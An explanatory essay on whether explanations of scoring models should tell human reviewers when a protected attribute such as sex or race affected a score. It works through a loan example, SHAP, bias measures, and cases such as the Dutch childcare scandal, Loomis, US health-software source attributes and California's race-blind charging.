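# Should AI explanations tell human overseers which protected attributes a model relied on?

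## What an explanation can tell a reviewer about protected attributes

An AI explanation is an account of how a model arrived at its output, given to someone who has to act on that output or answer for it. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use models that score people, and often an employee reads the score before making a decision. When a person's sex, race, age or disability affected the score, the explanation's designer has to choose whether to tell the employee. Naming the attribute may reveal a bias, but it may also lead the employee to discriminate or give them information that the law restricts them from using.

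That employee is the *reviewer*, the frontline person who decides an individual case after seeing the AI's recommendation. A reviewer can *override* the AI by deciding against its recommendation. An *auditor* is a person or body that examines many past decisions and can have the system changed, but does not decide individual cases.

A reviewer's power to override a model can affect whether its use is lawful. Austria's public employment service built a model called AMAS to score job seekers' chances of finding work. In September 2025 a federal court held that the system did not breach EU data protection law, because advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). By then the service had already had to delete the system's data, and the project was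 over, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported.

A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts decisions. A *proxy* is an unprotected feature that correlates with a protected attribute. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that never receives an applicant's sex but can still mark down people who attended women's colleges. Bias is *direct* if it enters a score through the protected attribute itself and *indirect* if it enters through a proxy.

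### How a feature attribution works

Suppose that a woman applies for a personal loan, and the bank's model recommends approval if it estimates at least a 50% chance that she will repay. The model is a logistic regression, a standard type in credit scoring. It assigns a number to each fact about the applicant and adds the numbers up. The sum is the log-odds of repayment, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that she repays to the chance that she defaults. A sum of zero means a 50% chance of repayment, and a negative sum means that she is more likely to default.

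| Input | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Base (the same for everyone) | +0.6 |
| Income | +0.5 |
| Loan size | −0.4 |
| Employment gap | −0.5 |
| Sex (coded 1 for women, 0 for men) | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **−0.3** |

The model converts the total into a probability of repayment, 1 / (1 + e^0.3), which is 0.43. This is below the threshold, so the model recommends refusal and the bank refuses the loan. For a man with the same income, loan and employment gap, the sex term would not apply. His total would be +0.2 and his estimated chance of repayment 55%, so the bank would approve the loan.

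The list in the table is a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each input's contribution to one score. A logistic model needs no separate tool to produce one. Geng, Liu and colleagues trained such a model on 39,239 consumer loans with 24 inputs each in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026). Each contribution is the model's coefficient for that input multiplied by the applicant's value, and the contributions plus the base add up exactly to the log-odds.

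An attribute can move a score without changing the decision. If an applicant's other terms came to +2.0, a contribution of −0.5 would lower their chance from 88% to 82%, and they would still be approved. A reviewer therefore needs the total as well as the contribution to tell whether the attribute changed the decision.

More complex models have no such list, so developers have to estimate one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method for doing this. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far each one shifts the expected output. The size of a shift can depend on which features came before, so SHAP averages each feature's shift over every possible order.

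SHAP measures contributions relative to an average applicant. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula is the weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. If half of the bank's applicants are women, the average of the sex variable is 0.5. The applicant's sex then contributes −0.25, every man's contributes +0.25, and the remaining −0.25 moves into the base. The model and the score are unchanged. But a loan officer who adds the 0.25 back gets a total of −0.05, or 49%, which is still a refusal, and could conclude that her sex made no difference to the outcome. Recoding her as a man gives 55% and an approval. Both figures are correct, but the first compares her with the average applicant and the second compares her with a man in her position.

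### What the loan officer might see

The bank could give its loan officer any of the following, alone or in combination.

| Kind of disclosure | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| None | "Chance of repayment 43%. Recommendation: refuse." |
| Model-level disclosure | The same, with a note: "This model uses income, loan size, employment history and sex." |
| Case-level disclosure | The same, with the list of contributions, including "Sex (woman): −0.5" |
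| Bias disclosure | The same, with a note: "This model recommends approval for 40% of women and 60% of men." |

*Case-level disclosure* means telling the reviewer that a protected attribute changed this person's score, and by how much. Goyal and colleagues used a version of it in an experiment on small loans. Participants saw an applicant's profile with a bar beside each feature. The bar was blue if the feature pushed the prediction towards on-time repayment and red if it pushed towards late repayment. In some conditions, one of the bars was for gender.

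*Model-level disclosure* means telling users that a model takes a protected attribute as an input, without reference to a particular case. US health software has had a similar rule. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, including the tool's intended population, training data and known risks, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to a nutrition label. A clinician could use one to learn what sort of tool had produced a score, but not why a particular patient had scored high. In October, Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reported that the final version of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026)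 eliminates the cards. Most of that rule takes effect 60 days after publication.

*Bias disclosure* means telling users how a model's outcomes or errors differ between groups. It can be a sentence, as in the table, or something more elaborate. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed a chart to people deciding simulated parole cases. A dotted line marked the size and direction of the AI's overall ethnic bias, and a bar for each feature showed that feature's share of it. To compute a feature's share for a real model, they propose measuring the gap between the groups, then repeatedly shuffling that feature's values at random across the data and measuring the gap again. The share is the original gap minus the average of the new ones. In the experiment, they instead generated the charts from random numbers, to control how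 biased each model looked. A reviewer could easily mistake such a chart for a feature attribution, because the two look much alike. A long bar for ethnicity means that ethnicity drives the gap between groups, but it doesn't show whether ethnicity moved the score of the candidate on the screen.

Leaving out the sex term is hard if the bank wants to explain the rest of the score. The base and the three other contributions add up to +0.2, but the score is −0.3, so an officer who does the sum will notice that something is missing. To avoid this, the bank can leave out the numbers or fold the sex term into the base, which then becomes +0.1 for women and +0.6 for men.

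How much disclosure adds depends on what the reviewer already knows. An officer who has met the applicant, or read her first name on the form, knows that she is a woman, and case-level disclosure adds only that this lowered her score. The participants in the parole study also knew each candidate's sex and ethnicity, because every file listed both and included a photograph. An officer who works from an anonymous online form learns the applicant's sex and its effect from the same line of the explanation. Deleting the word "woman" would not hide her sex, because with this coding only women have a sex contribution other than zero, and with SHAP the contribution is negative for women and positive for men. Model-level disclosure and bias disclosure do not reveal the applicant's sex in the loan case, but they can help a reviewer infer a protected attribute when a proxy is involved. Some participants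 in Goyal and colleagues' study saw an applicant's university but not the applicant's gender, and then received a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women, after which they could guess applicants' genders.

Proxies also limit what a feature attribution can reveal, since it lists only the inputs the model received. If the bank drops sex and retrains the model, the model may use the employment gap as a partial substitute if women in the bank's records took more time out to raise children. The officer would then see a larger negative number beside "Employment gap" and no mention of sex.

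### Measuring bias over many cases

The applicant's −0.5 describes one score. It doesn't show whether the bank's model disadvantages women as a group, which can be measured in several ways.

The *parity ratio* is the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. In each round of Goyal and colleagues' experiment, a participant saw five women and five men, and the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, which gives a ratio of 40% to 60%, or 0.67. US anti-discrimination practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and the bias disclosure in the experiment told participants that the model had failed this "80% rule". The ratio is very unstable with so few cases. A participant who overrode the model and predicted repayment for one more woman would raise it to 1. For the same reason, a loan officer can't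 learn much from the ratio for a single morning's files.

The parity ratio doesn't account for whether the decisions were right. *Error-rate gaps* compare how often a model is wrong about each group. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to the bank, and 50 in each group would repay.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 30 | 42 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 18 |
| Refused, would repay | 20 | 8 |
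| Refused, would default | 40 | 32 |

The parity ratio is again 0.67. Of the people who would repay, the model wrongly refuses 40% of the women and 16% of the men, a gap of 24 percentage points. Of those who would default, it wrongly approves 20% of the women and 36% of the men, a gap of 16 points. Daish and colleagues based their chart on a different measure, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Here that share is 75% for women and 70% for men, so the model scores slightly better for women on this measure. The message of a bias disclosure can therefore depend on which measure it reports.

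The sign of a contribution also doesn't show which group comes off worse. AMAS was also a logistic model in its published form, and Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, found a coefficient of −0.14 for "female" in its documentation. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, later rebuilt the version for young adults and ran it on records of job seekers in Vienna. The rebuilt model placed women in the group with high chances of work 19 percentage points more often than men. Among people who did not find work, the share wrongly rated as having high chances was also 19 points higher for women. The service planned to give the high-chance group less support, so these errors would have deprived women of help they needed.

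The test sample was small (about 200 people), and AMAS had many versions with their own coefficients, so this is not a clean test of the −0.14 coefficient. Even so, groups also differ in their other inputs, and those differences can outweigh the term for sex. A caseworker who saw only a negative number beside "female" could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which group the system favoured.

### How the attribute gets into the model

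Goyal and colleagues note that US law bars lenders from considering gender, and they had to add an invented gender column to real loan data for their study. An American bank could not lawfully use the model in the running example. In other settings, developers include protected attributes openly. Age and sex affect the risk of many diseases, and a clinical model without them may be less accurate for everyone. The Austrian employment service defended its use of gender on similar grounds, saying that its model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The model counted care duties only for women, because in the service's data these duties had hardly any effect on men's prospects. Caseworkers were to tell clients which factors had most influenced their classification, so some women might have been told that their sex was one of them.

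A model can also use information about a protected attribute that nobody was asked to provide. A company may infer sex from a first name, or ethnicity from a surname and an address. Free text can reveal these attributes too. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), people used an AI's help to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. One of the study's two models relied on gendered words, and its explanations highlighted those words.

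A language model that reads a whole loan file may come across signs of the applicant's sex, such as a maternity payment in a bank statement, but it has no coefficient for sex that the bank could disclose or withhold. The bank can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer may be unreliable. Geng and colleagues found that language models ranked the inputs to a credit score poorly unless they had been given the correct ranking.

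### Three answers and where they part

Some argue that an explanation should tell the reviewer which protected attributes the model relied on, because the reviewer is the last person who can stop a biased recommendation before it reaches the applicant. Others argue that the reviewer should not see the attribute at all, because people cannot hold against an applicant what they do not know about her. Still others would send the information to an auditor, who can compare thousands of cases and have the model changed.

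Their disagreement is partly about how people behave. A loan officer who reads "Sex (woman): −0.5" might override the refusal, or might take the number as evidence that women are bad risks. If the line makes the officer think about the applicant's sex, it is unclear whether the officer can disregard it when asked. Officers' own views and targets may also determine how they use the information. The remaining questions are whether the officer may lawfully add the 0.5 back, and whether −0.5 accurately describes what the model did.

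## The case for telling the reviewer

Supporters of disclosure argue that nobody can properly defend a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The bank's loan officer decides the application and has to defend a refusal if the applicant complains. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A loan officer who has to answer for a score without knowing what affected it is in a similar position.

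Suppose the bank hides the sex term by folding it into the base. The officer sees a base of +0.1, then +0.5 for income, −0.4 for the size of the loan and −0.5 for the employment gap, and can accurately tell the applicant that the model would approve a smaller loan. If the loan's contribution is proportional to its size, she would have to cut her request to a quarter, which would change that contribution to −0.1 and bring her total to zero, an estimated 50% chance of repayment. A man with the same income and employment gap could borrow one and a half times what she asked for, which is six times the most the model would approve for her. The officer would never learn this without happening to compare the base in the applicant's file with the base in a man's, and would advise her in good faith to borrow less.

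An auditor may find the bias next year and have the model changed, but only the loan officer can act in time for this applicant. Some evidence suggests that reviewers with real authority change many outcomes. Medicare, the US public insurer, is running a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the figure to 84%, Nonalgorithmic reported, so they approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. But those clinicians were judging clinical requests and could form their own view. A loan officer who has only the facts that went into the score has much less basis for questioning it, and an explanation that leaves out the sex term removes one of the few grounds for disagreeing.

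Supporters also argue that human oversight is nominal when reviewers aren't told the model's reasons. Legislators and courts often accept an AI system on the condition that a human can overrule it. The Austrian court that cleared AMAS gave weight to the advisers' power to override, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interpret the systems' output. An officer who sees only "43%, refuse" can't check the model's reasoning, and can only follow the model every time or override it on a hunch.

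This argument supports case-level disclosure more directly than weaker kinds of disclosure, because an officer who knows only that the model uses sex cannot tell whether sex changed this decision. But the argument also depends on the officer using the information to counter the bias, which experimenters have tested, and on the law allowing this. In most of the relevant public cases, reviewers received less than case-level disclosure, so the cases are clearer evidence of the harm of withholding information than of the benefit of disclosing it.

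### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that the model used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an input and gave higher risk scores to those who did not. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but the authority gave them no information about why an application had scored highly.

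The tax authority could suspend a family's payments while it investigated, and, as it then read the law, a small mistake such as a missing signature could mean repaying the whole benefit. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many on low incomes, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020) that the handling of the benefit had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

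The case closely fits the argument for disclosure. The model treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, and the human reviewing each flagged file had no way of knowing that nationality had contributed to the flag. A line reading "Not a Dutch national: raises risk" would at least have given officials something to question or report.

It is less clear that the line would have protected the families. Much of the unequal treatment happened before a file reached an official, because the model selected which files to check. If Dutch and foreign parents had made mistakes equally often, an official who judged every flagged file fairly would still have caught more foreign parents, because the model flagged more of their files. The official would never have seen the unflagged files of Dutch parents who had made the same mistakes. Some officials also used nationality on their own initiative. After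 a report of suspected fraud by a group of Ghanaian nationals, they searched for Ghanaian benefit applicants in general. Officials who thought this way might have read the line as confirmation of their suspicions. The penalties came from the authority's harsh application of the law, which an explanation of the score would not have softened.

Amnesty called on governments to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity in scoring people for the risk of crime or fraud, which goes further than showing officials when a model relied on nationality.

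### Written warnings to judges in *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could consider a risk score when the model behind it was secret and took account of sex. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Three bars, on a scale from one to ten, showed his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, and all three were high. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

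Loomis argued, among other things, that the use of sex violated his right to due process. He said that COMPAS counted being male towards the risk score itself, while the state said that it used sex only to compare each offender with others of the same sex. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so neither side could settle the point. The court accepted the use of sex anyway, reasoning that men and women reoffend at different rates and that a tool that ignored this would be less accurate for both. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in choosing the sentence.

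Supporters of disclosure find that last step weak. If sex raised the score and the score influenced the judge, then sex influenced the sentence, even if the judge never thought about it. The judge could not have said how much it did, and Loomis could not have proved it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

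The court required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to carry a written warning to the judge. It makes five points:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
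- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- The developer designed the tool for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

None of the five mentions sex, the one protected attribute that both sides agreed the tool used. The third is a weak form of bias disclosure about race, since it neither confirms that there is a disparity nor gives its size. A comparable note for the loan officer would read, "Some studies question whether this model underrates women." An officer who took it seriously would still not know whether to add 0.5, 0.1 or nothing to the applicant's score.

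No published study seems to have compared Wisconsin sentences before and after the warnings, so their effect is unknown. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* predicted that they would do little, partly because judges learn from them that criticisms exist but not how strong the criticisms are. This is plausible, but it is only a prediction. The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

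### The rise and removal of "source attributes" in US health software

American regulators tried a more systematic form of disclosure in medicine. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that holds patients' records. MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency* reports that certified products support care delivered by more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians. In January 2024, ONC published a rule known as HTI-1, which revised the certification criteria for "decision support interventions", meaning tools that advise on a patient's care (ONC, 2024). The health department said the rule was meant to give clinical users a consistent set of information about the algorithms they use to make decisions.

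The text of the criterion, in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists the source attributes that the software had to support. Those that bear on protected attributes are these:

| Source attribute | What a user could learn | Kind of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Use of race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and health status | Whether the tool takes each of these as an input | Model-level |
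| Demographic representativeness | Which groups the training data covered | Background to the model |
| Approach to fairness | What the developer did to reduce bias | Background to the model |
| Fairness in test data, outside data and local data | How fairly the tool performed when someone measured it | Bias disclosure |

The rule counted each item in the first row as a separate attribute for tools built on published guidelines, but counted the whole row as one of the 31 attributes for predictive tools. Developers could mark some of the other attributes as unavailable, including fairness in outside and local data, but the rule didn't let them do this for the list of inputs. A clinician could therefore find out that a sepsis model used age and sex.

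The information also did not have to appear beside the score. The software had to make it available to "a limited set of identified users", and the plain-language description could be on the screen, a few clicks down or behind a link, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explained. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

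By the end of 2025, the requirement's first year, the agency wanted to abolish it. In the proposal for a new rule, HTI-5, ASTP/ONC (2025), as the agency was then called, gave several reasons:

- Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or the technical background to engage with the information. The agency knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed a source attribute.
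- It had found no evidence of better care. In 2024 it had estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone, by leading hospitals to choose more accurate models. It now understood that such benefits were not materialising.
- The requirement burdened developers of certified software, while other companies selling similar AI had no such duty.
- Developers had said that the rules held back innovation. The agency also had to follow a presidential order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

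ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. According to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, it had proposed to cut 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but cut 14 and revised seven. It dropped many of its other proposed cuts but kept this one. Pennic lists the removed paragraphs, which cover the source attributes, users' access to them, and the developer's duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The removal takes effect on December 28, 2026.

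The proposal's wording keeps the requirements on how people activate and use decision tools. Certified software would still have to let authorised users activate the tools and configure them by role, and let users send feedback on the guideline-based ones. It would also still have to support guideline-based tools that use at least one demographic item, such as the patient's sex, but its developer would no longer have to tell anyone that a tool uses that item.

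### Whether anyone read them

The agency's first reason, that busy people don't look at the information, is also the main practical objection to telling reviewers anything. Its evidence for this was thin. The reports came from an association of developers, who bore the cost of the requirement, and the criterion did not require anyone to record or publish how often users opened the descriptions. There would probably have been no public evidence of use even if clinicians were reading them, particularly within the first year.

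The California Department of Justice (2026) disputed the claim in a public comment. It began asking hospitals in 2022 how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many replied that they could not see how a tool worked, because the vendor treated the details as proprietary, and that they relied on the vendor's assurance that it was unbiased. Providers told the department that they wanted clear and complete information. The comment also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The department argued that if some providers found model cards hard to use, the agency should improve the cards instead of dropping them.

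This is good evidence that hospitals want the information, but weak evidence that clinicians consult it. People can rate transparency as important without ever opening a model card. Nonalgorithmic, which criticised the removal, accepted that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some said that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools, govern their use and check their safety. That may well be right, but it supports the agency's point about the reviewer. Choosing a tool for a whole hospital is a different job from deciding on one patient, so the cards' value to hospital teams doesn't show that the doctor should be told.

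The objection also does not fully apply to case-level disclosure. A model card has the same content for every patient, and a user may have to search for it. "Sex (woman): −0.5" would appear next to the loan officer's recommendation, on the file where it mattered, and would take a second to read. Even if clinicians neglect model cards as widely as the agency believes, that is weak evidence that an officer would miss that line.

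A list of inputs can also fail to reveal bias, as an example in the California comment shows. The comment cites a 2019 study in *Science* of a widely used model that chose patients for extra care. The model used patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, their costs were lower, and the model underestimated how ill they were. A clinician who looked up "use of race" would have learned that race was not an input, and might have trusted the model more as a result. Only the fairness measurements, or a close look at what the model predicted, could have revealed the bias. Some hospitals in the California inquiry made a similar mistake by removing race from their data without reporting any check on whether the bias was gone.

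### The remaining duty on hospitals

A federal civil rights regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, still requires health providers and insurers that receive federal money to examine the inputs of tools that support decisions about patients' care. The health department issued it in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination, and it forbids discriminating through these tools. Since May 2025, providers and insurers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

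The nondiscrimination rule is still in force, and HTI-5 makes it more important. Nonalgorithmic reported that one of ONC's reasons for ending the source attributes was that algorithm safety fell under the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and the nondiscrimination rule. Many decision tools inside patient records fall outside the device rules, so the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for them.

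The rule does not require anyone to tell the reviewer. The duty falls on the hospital as an organisation, which could meet it by keeping an inventory that no doctor ever sees. In 2024 ONC presented the source attributes as a way for clinicians to get information that would help them comply with the rule. From December 28, a hospital that wants to know whether its sepsis model uses race will have to test the model itself or negotiate for the answer in its contract with the developer.

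## The case for keeping it from the reviewer

Opponents of disclosure argue that people can't misuse what they don't know, and that good intentions are not enough because much bias is unconscious. *Race-Blind Charging* (Commission on State Mandates, 2026) reports that the California legislature gave that reason in 2022 when it told prosecutors to make a first decision on each case without knowing anyone's race. Jeff Reisig, the district attorney whose pilot programme inspired the law, said in an interview for *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025), "We don't have to know the race of anybody."

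Another worry is that an officer could easily read a line such as "Sex (woman): −0.5" as one more finding about the applicant, since it appears in the same list as her income, to the same decimal place. The number is an estimate, from the bank's past loans, of how repayment differed between women and men with the same income, loan and employment gap. The only fact about this applicant that it uses is her sex. The officer could also count it twice. The 43% already includes the −0.5, so an officer who becomes warier after reading the line marks her down again for her sex.

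### Race as expert evidence in *Buck v. Davis*

The US Supreme Court described this kind of harm in *Buck v. Davis* (2017), where a psychologist's authority backed the generalisation. A Texas jury had convicted Duane Buck, a Black man, of murdering two people in 1995. The jurors could sentence him to death only if they unanimously found, beyond a reasonable doubt, that he was likely to be violent in future. Buck's own lawyer called the psychologist, Walter Quijano, who had concluded that Buck probably would not be. But according to Midpage's *Buck v. Davis*, Quijano's report also contained the line "Race. Black: Increased probability". The prosecutor questioned Quijano about it and relied on the testimony in closing. The jurors read the expert reports during deliberations and sentenced Buck to death.

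That line closely resembles a feature attribution, because it names an attribute and gives the direction of its effect. The report's overall conclusion still favoured Buck. A woman would be in a similar position if the bank's model recommended approving her even though the sex term counted against her.

The Court held, six to two, that Buck's lawyer had failed to represent him effectively (SCOTUSblog, *Buck v. Davis*). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the expert's testimony seemed to offer jurors "hard statistical evidence" on a question that otherwise called for speculation. Texas argued that the testimony had been brief, but Roberts replied that "[s]ome toxins can be deadly in small doses" (quoted by the National Association for Public Defense). He also noted that Buck's earlier violence had involved romantic relationships with women, which he was unlikely to have in prison, but that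 "Buck would always be black" (New York Times). Similarly, the loan applicant can ask for a smaller loan but can do nothing about the sex term. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that the other evidence would have led to the same sentence. Buck later received a life sentence.

*Buck* concerned a lawyer's conduct in a capital trial, so it does not settle what a bank may show its staff. The Court objected to the use of race as evidence of dangerousness. If Quijano had raised his estimate because Buck was Black and then left that reason out of his report, the jurors would have received an opinion distorted by race, and nobody could have challenged it. *Buck* is therefore a strong argument against having a sex term in the model, but a weaker one for keeping the term and hiding it from the reviewer.

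### How race-blind charging works

Prosecutors in California have gone furthest in putting the idea into practice. They decide whether to charge a suspect mostly by reading police reports, which makes it possible to hide race from them at first. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, describe the procedure they designed:

1. Software searches the police officer's narrative for explicit mentions of race, hair and eye colour, names, addresses and neighbourhoods. It also removes the names of police officers, because a prosecutor may remember where an officer is stationed. A labelled placeholder replaces each item, so the prosecutor can still tell the victim from the suspect.
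2. On the first working morning after the suspect's booking into jail, a prosecutor reads the redacted narrative with the proposed charges and some basic facts, including the suspect's age and sex. The prosecutor records one of four answers, from "charge" to "discharge", with a brief comment.
3. A day or two later, the same prosecutor reviews the full file, including the original report and any photographs or video, and makes the final decision.
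4. If the final decision differs from the first, the prosecutor has to explain the change in writing.

Race is hidden only for the first decision. The second review exists because nobody can usefully redact a video, and because redaction may remove something that matters to the case. The written explanation is meant to make prosecutors think before changing a decision once they learn a suspect's race.

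### The San Francisco and Yolo pilots

Between late 2019 and early 2020, the researchers tried the system in a large district attorney's office, where prosecutors completed just over 400 race-blind reviews. They did not name the county, but the Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* lists San Francisco and Yolo as its two pilot sites, and the dates fit San Francisco.

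The team first tested whether a reader could still guess a suspect's race after redaction. A team member read redacted reports and estimated the chance that each involved a Black suspect, then picked out the one that did from pairs of reports. Models also guessed race, using different amounts of information. The team scored the reader and the models by AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen case with a Black suspect above a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect guessing scores 1.

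| Guesser | Information | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Alleged crime only | 0.63 |
| Person | Redacted reports, one at a time | 0.65 |
| Person | Redacted reports, in pairs | 0.70 |
| Model | Redacted reports and basic facts | 0.75 |
| Model | Full file, without the suspect's recorded race | 0.92 |

A prosecutor has to know the alleged crime, so redaction could lower the score only to roughly 0.63. The person scored little higher than that. The model scored somewhat higher, so some cues survived redaction, and an experienced prosecutor might notice them too. In a comparison with 30 narratives redacted by hand, the software caught 97% of what it should have removed, and 93% of its redactions were correct.

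The effect on charging was harder to measure. The researchers planned to assign cases at random, but a supervisor could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the blind review. Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the cases that went through blind review and 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the researchers estimated that blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9. The 95% confidence interval, 0.6 to 1.4, includes sizeable effects in either direction. For Hispanic suspects, the raw charging rate was 68% with blind review and 51% without, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

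Even a precise estimate would have been weak evidence on whether blinding reduces bias, because there was little bias to reduce. The team found no significant racial difference in the office's charging decisions over the previous six years, after adjusting for the facts of the case and the suspect's record.

Prosecutors in the pilot also reversed their blind decision in 144 of 416 cases (35%). Most reversals favoured the suspect, with 95 going from charging to dismissal and 49 from dismissal to charging. New evidence at the second stage could explain many of them. The researchers also suggested that prosecutors may be more punitive when a file contains no personal details, or may have leaned towards charging at the blind stage to avoid having to justify a later switch from dismissal. If the lack of personal details does make prosecutors more punitive, blinding could harm suspects of every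 race.

Yolo County, a smaller jurisdiction near Sacramento, built the software into its case system in 2021. In Route Fifty's *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm* (2021), Reisig said there was no sign that prosecutors changed their decisions once they learned a suspect's race. He later told Poggio that a study had found no statistically significant variation in charging by race, but Poggio's article cites no publication. As in San Francisco, the office may have had little bias to begin with.

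### California's statewide rule

California made a version of the Yolo system compulsory for cases that prosecutors receive from January 1, 2025. Section 741 of the Penal Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, keeps that system's two stages. First, a prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted facts decides whether to charge, but doesn't choose the charges. Then the case gets a full review with all the evidence. If the second decision reverses the first, the office must record the change and the reason for it, and generally has to disclose both on request once the case is over. Offices may exclude certain cases, including homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence and sex crimes.

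The rule is expensive given how little evidence there is that it has an effect. Poggio reported that offices using the lab's software informally estimated they spent about 20% more time on each blind-reviewed case. San Francisco, where the method began, had not yet launched it because the district attorney wanted another $1.4 million. Santa Clara County estimated its costs for the 2025–26 financial year at $4.3 million, while the much smaller Sutter County expected to spend about $21,000. In August 2026 the Commission on State Mandates decided that California must reimburse its counties and cities.

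*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested how well the newest redaction software works. Prosecutors used this software, which relies on a language model, for at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The researchers gathered 4,879 police reports from 42 states. In a sample of 1,067, the software left at least one name, mention of race or description of skin colour in only 3.3% of narratives.

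The state's list of what to remove was the larger problem. Walia and colleagues had a language model rate the racial cues in 1,445 reports, then fitted statistical models that used those ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-white. They measured AUC within each county, since prosecutors already know which county they work in. The AUC was 0.82 with all the cues, 0.70 after perfect compliance with the state's rules, and 0.63 after also removing locations, hairstyles and eye colour, as this software does. A model given only the alleged offence, the county's demographics and a few basic features of the narrative scored 0.53. The extra redactions removed about 43% of the signal that the state's rules left above that baseline.

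A language model may infer more or less than a prosecutor does, so these figures are only a guide to what people would guess. They do show that removing the obvious labels can leave much of the information in place. If a bank removed "Sex" from its officer's screen, the officer could still guess it from first names, employers and maternity payments.

### The randomised trial

A much larger trial should show whether blinding changes decisions. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a plan to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to either blind or ordinary review. They will mainly test whether blind review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else. They will also measure any change in the overall charging rate and how much time the extra review takes.

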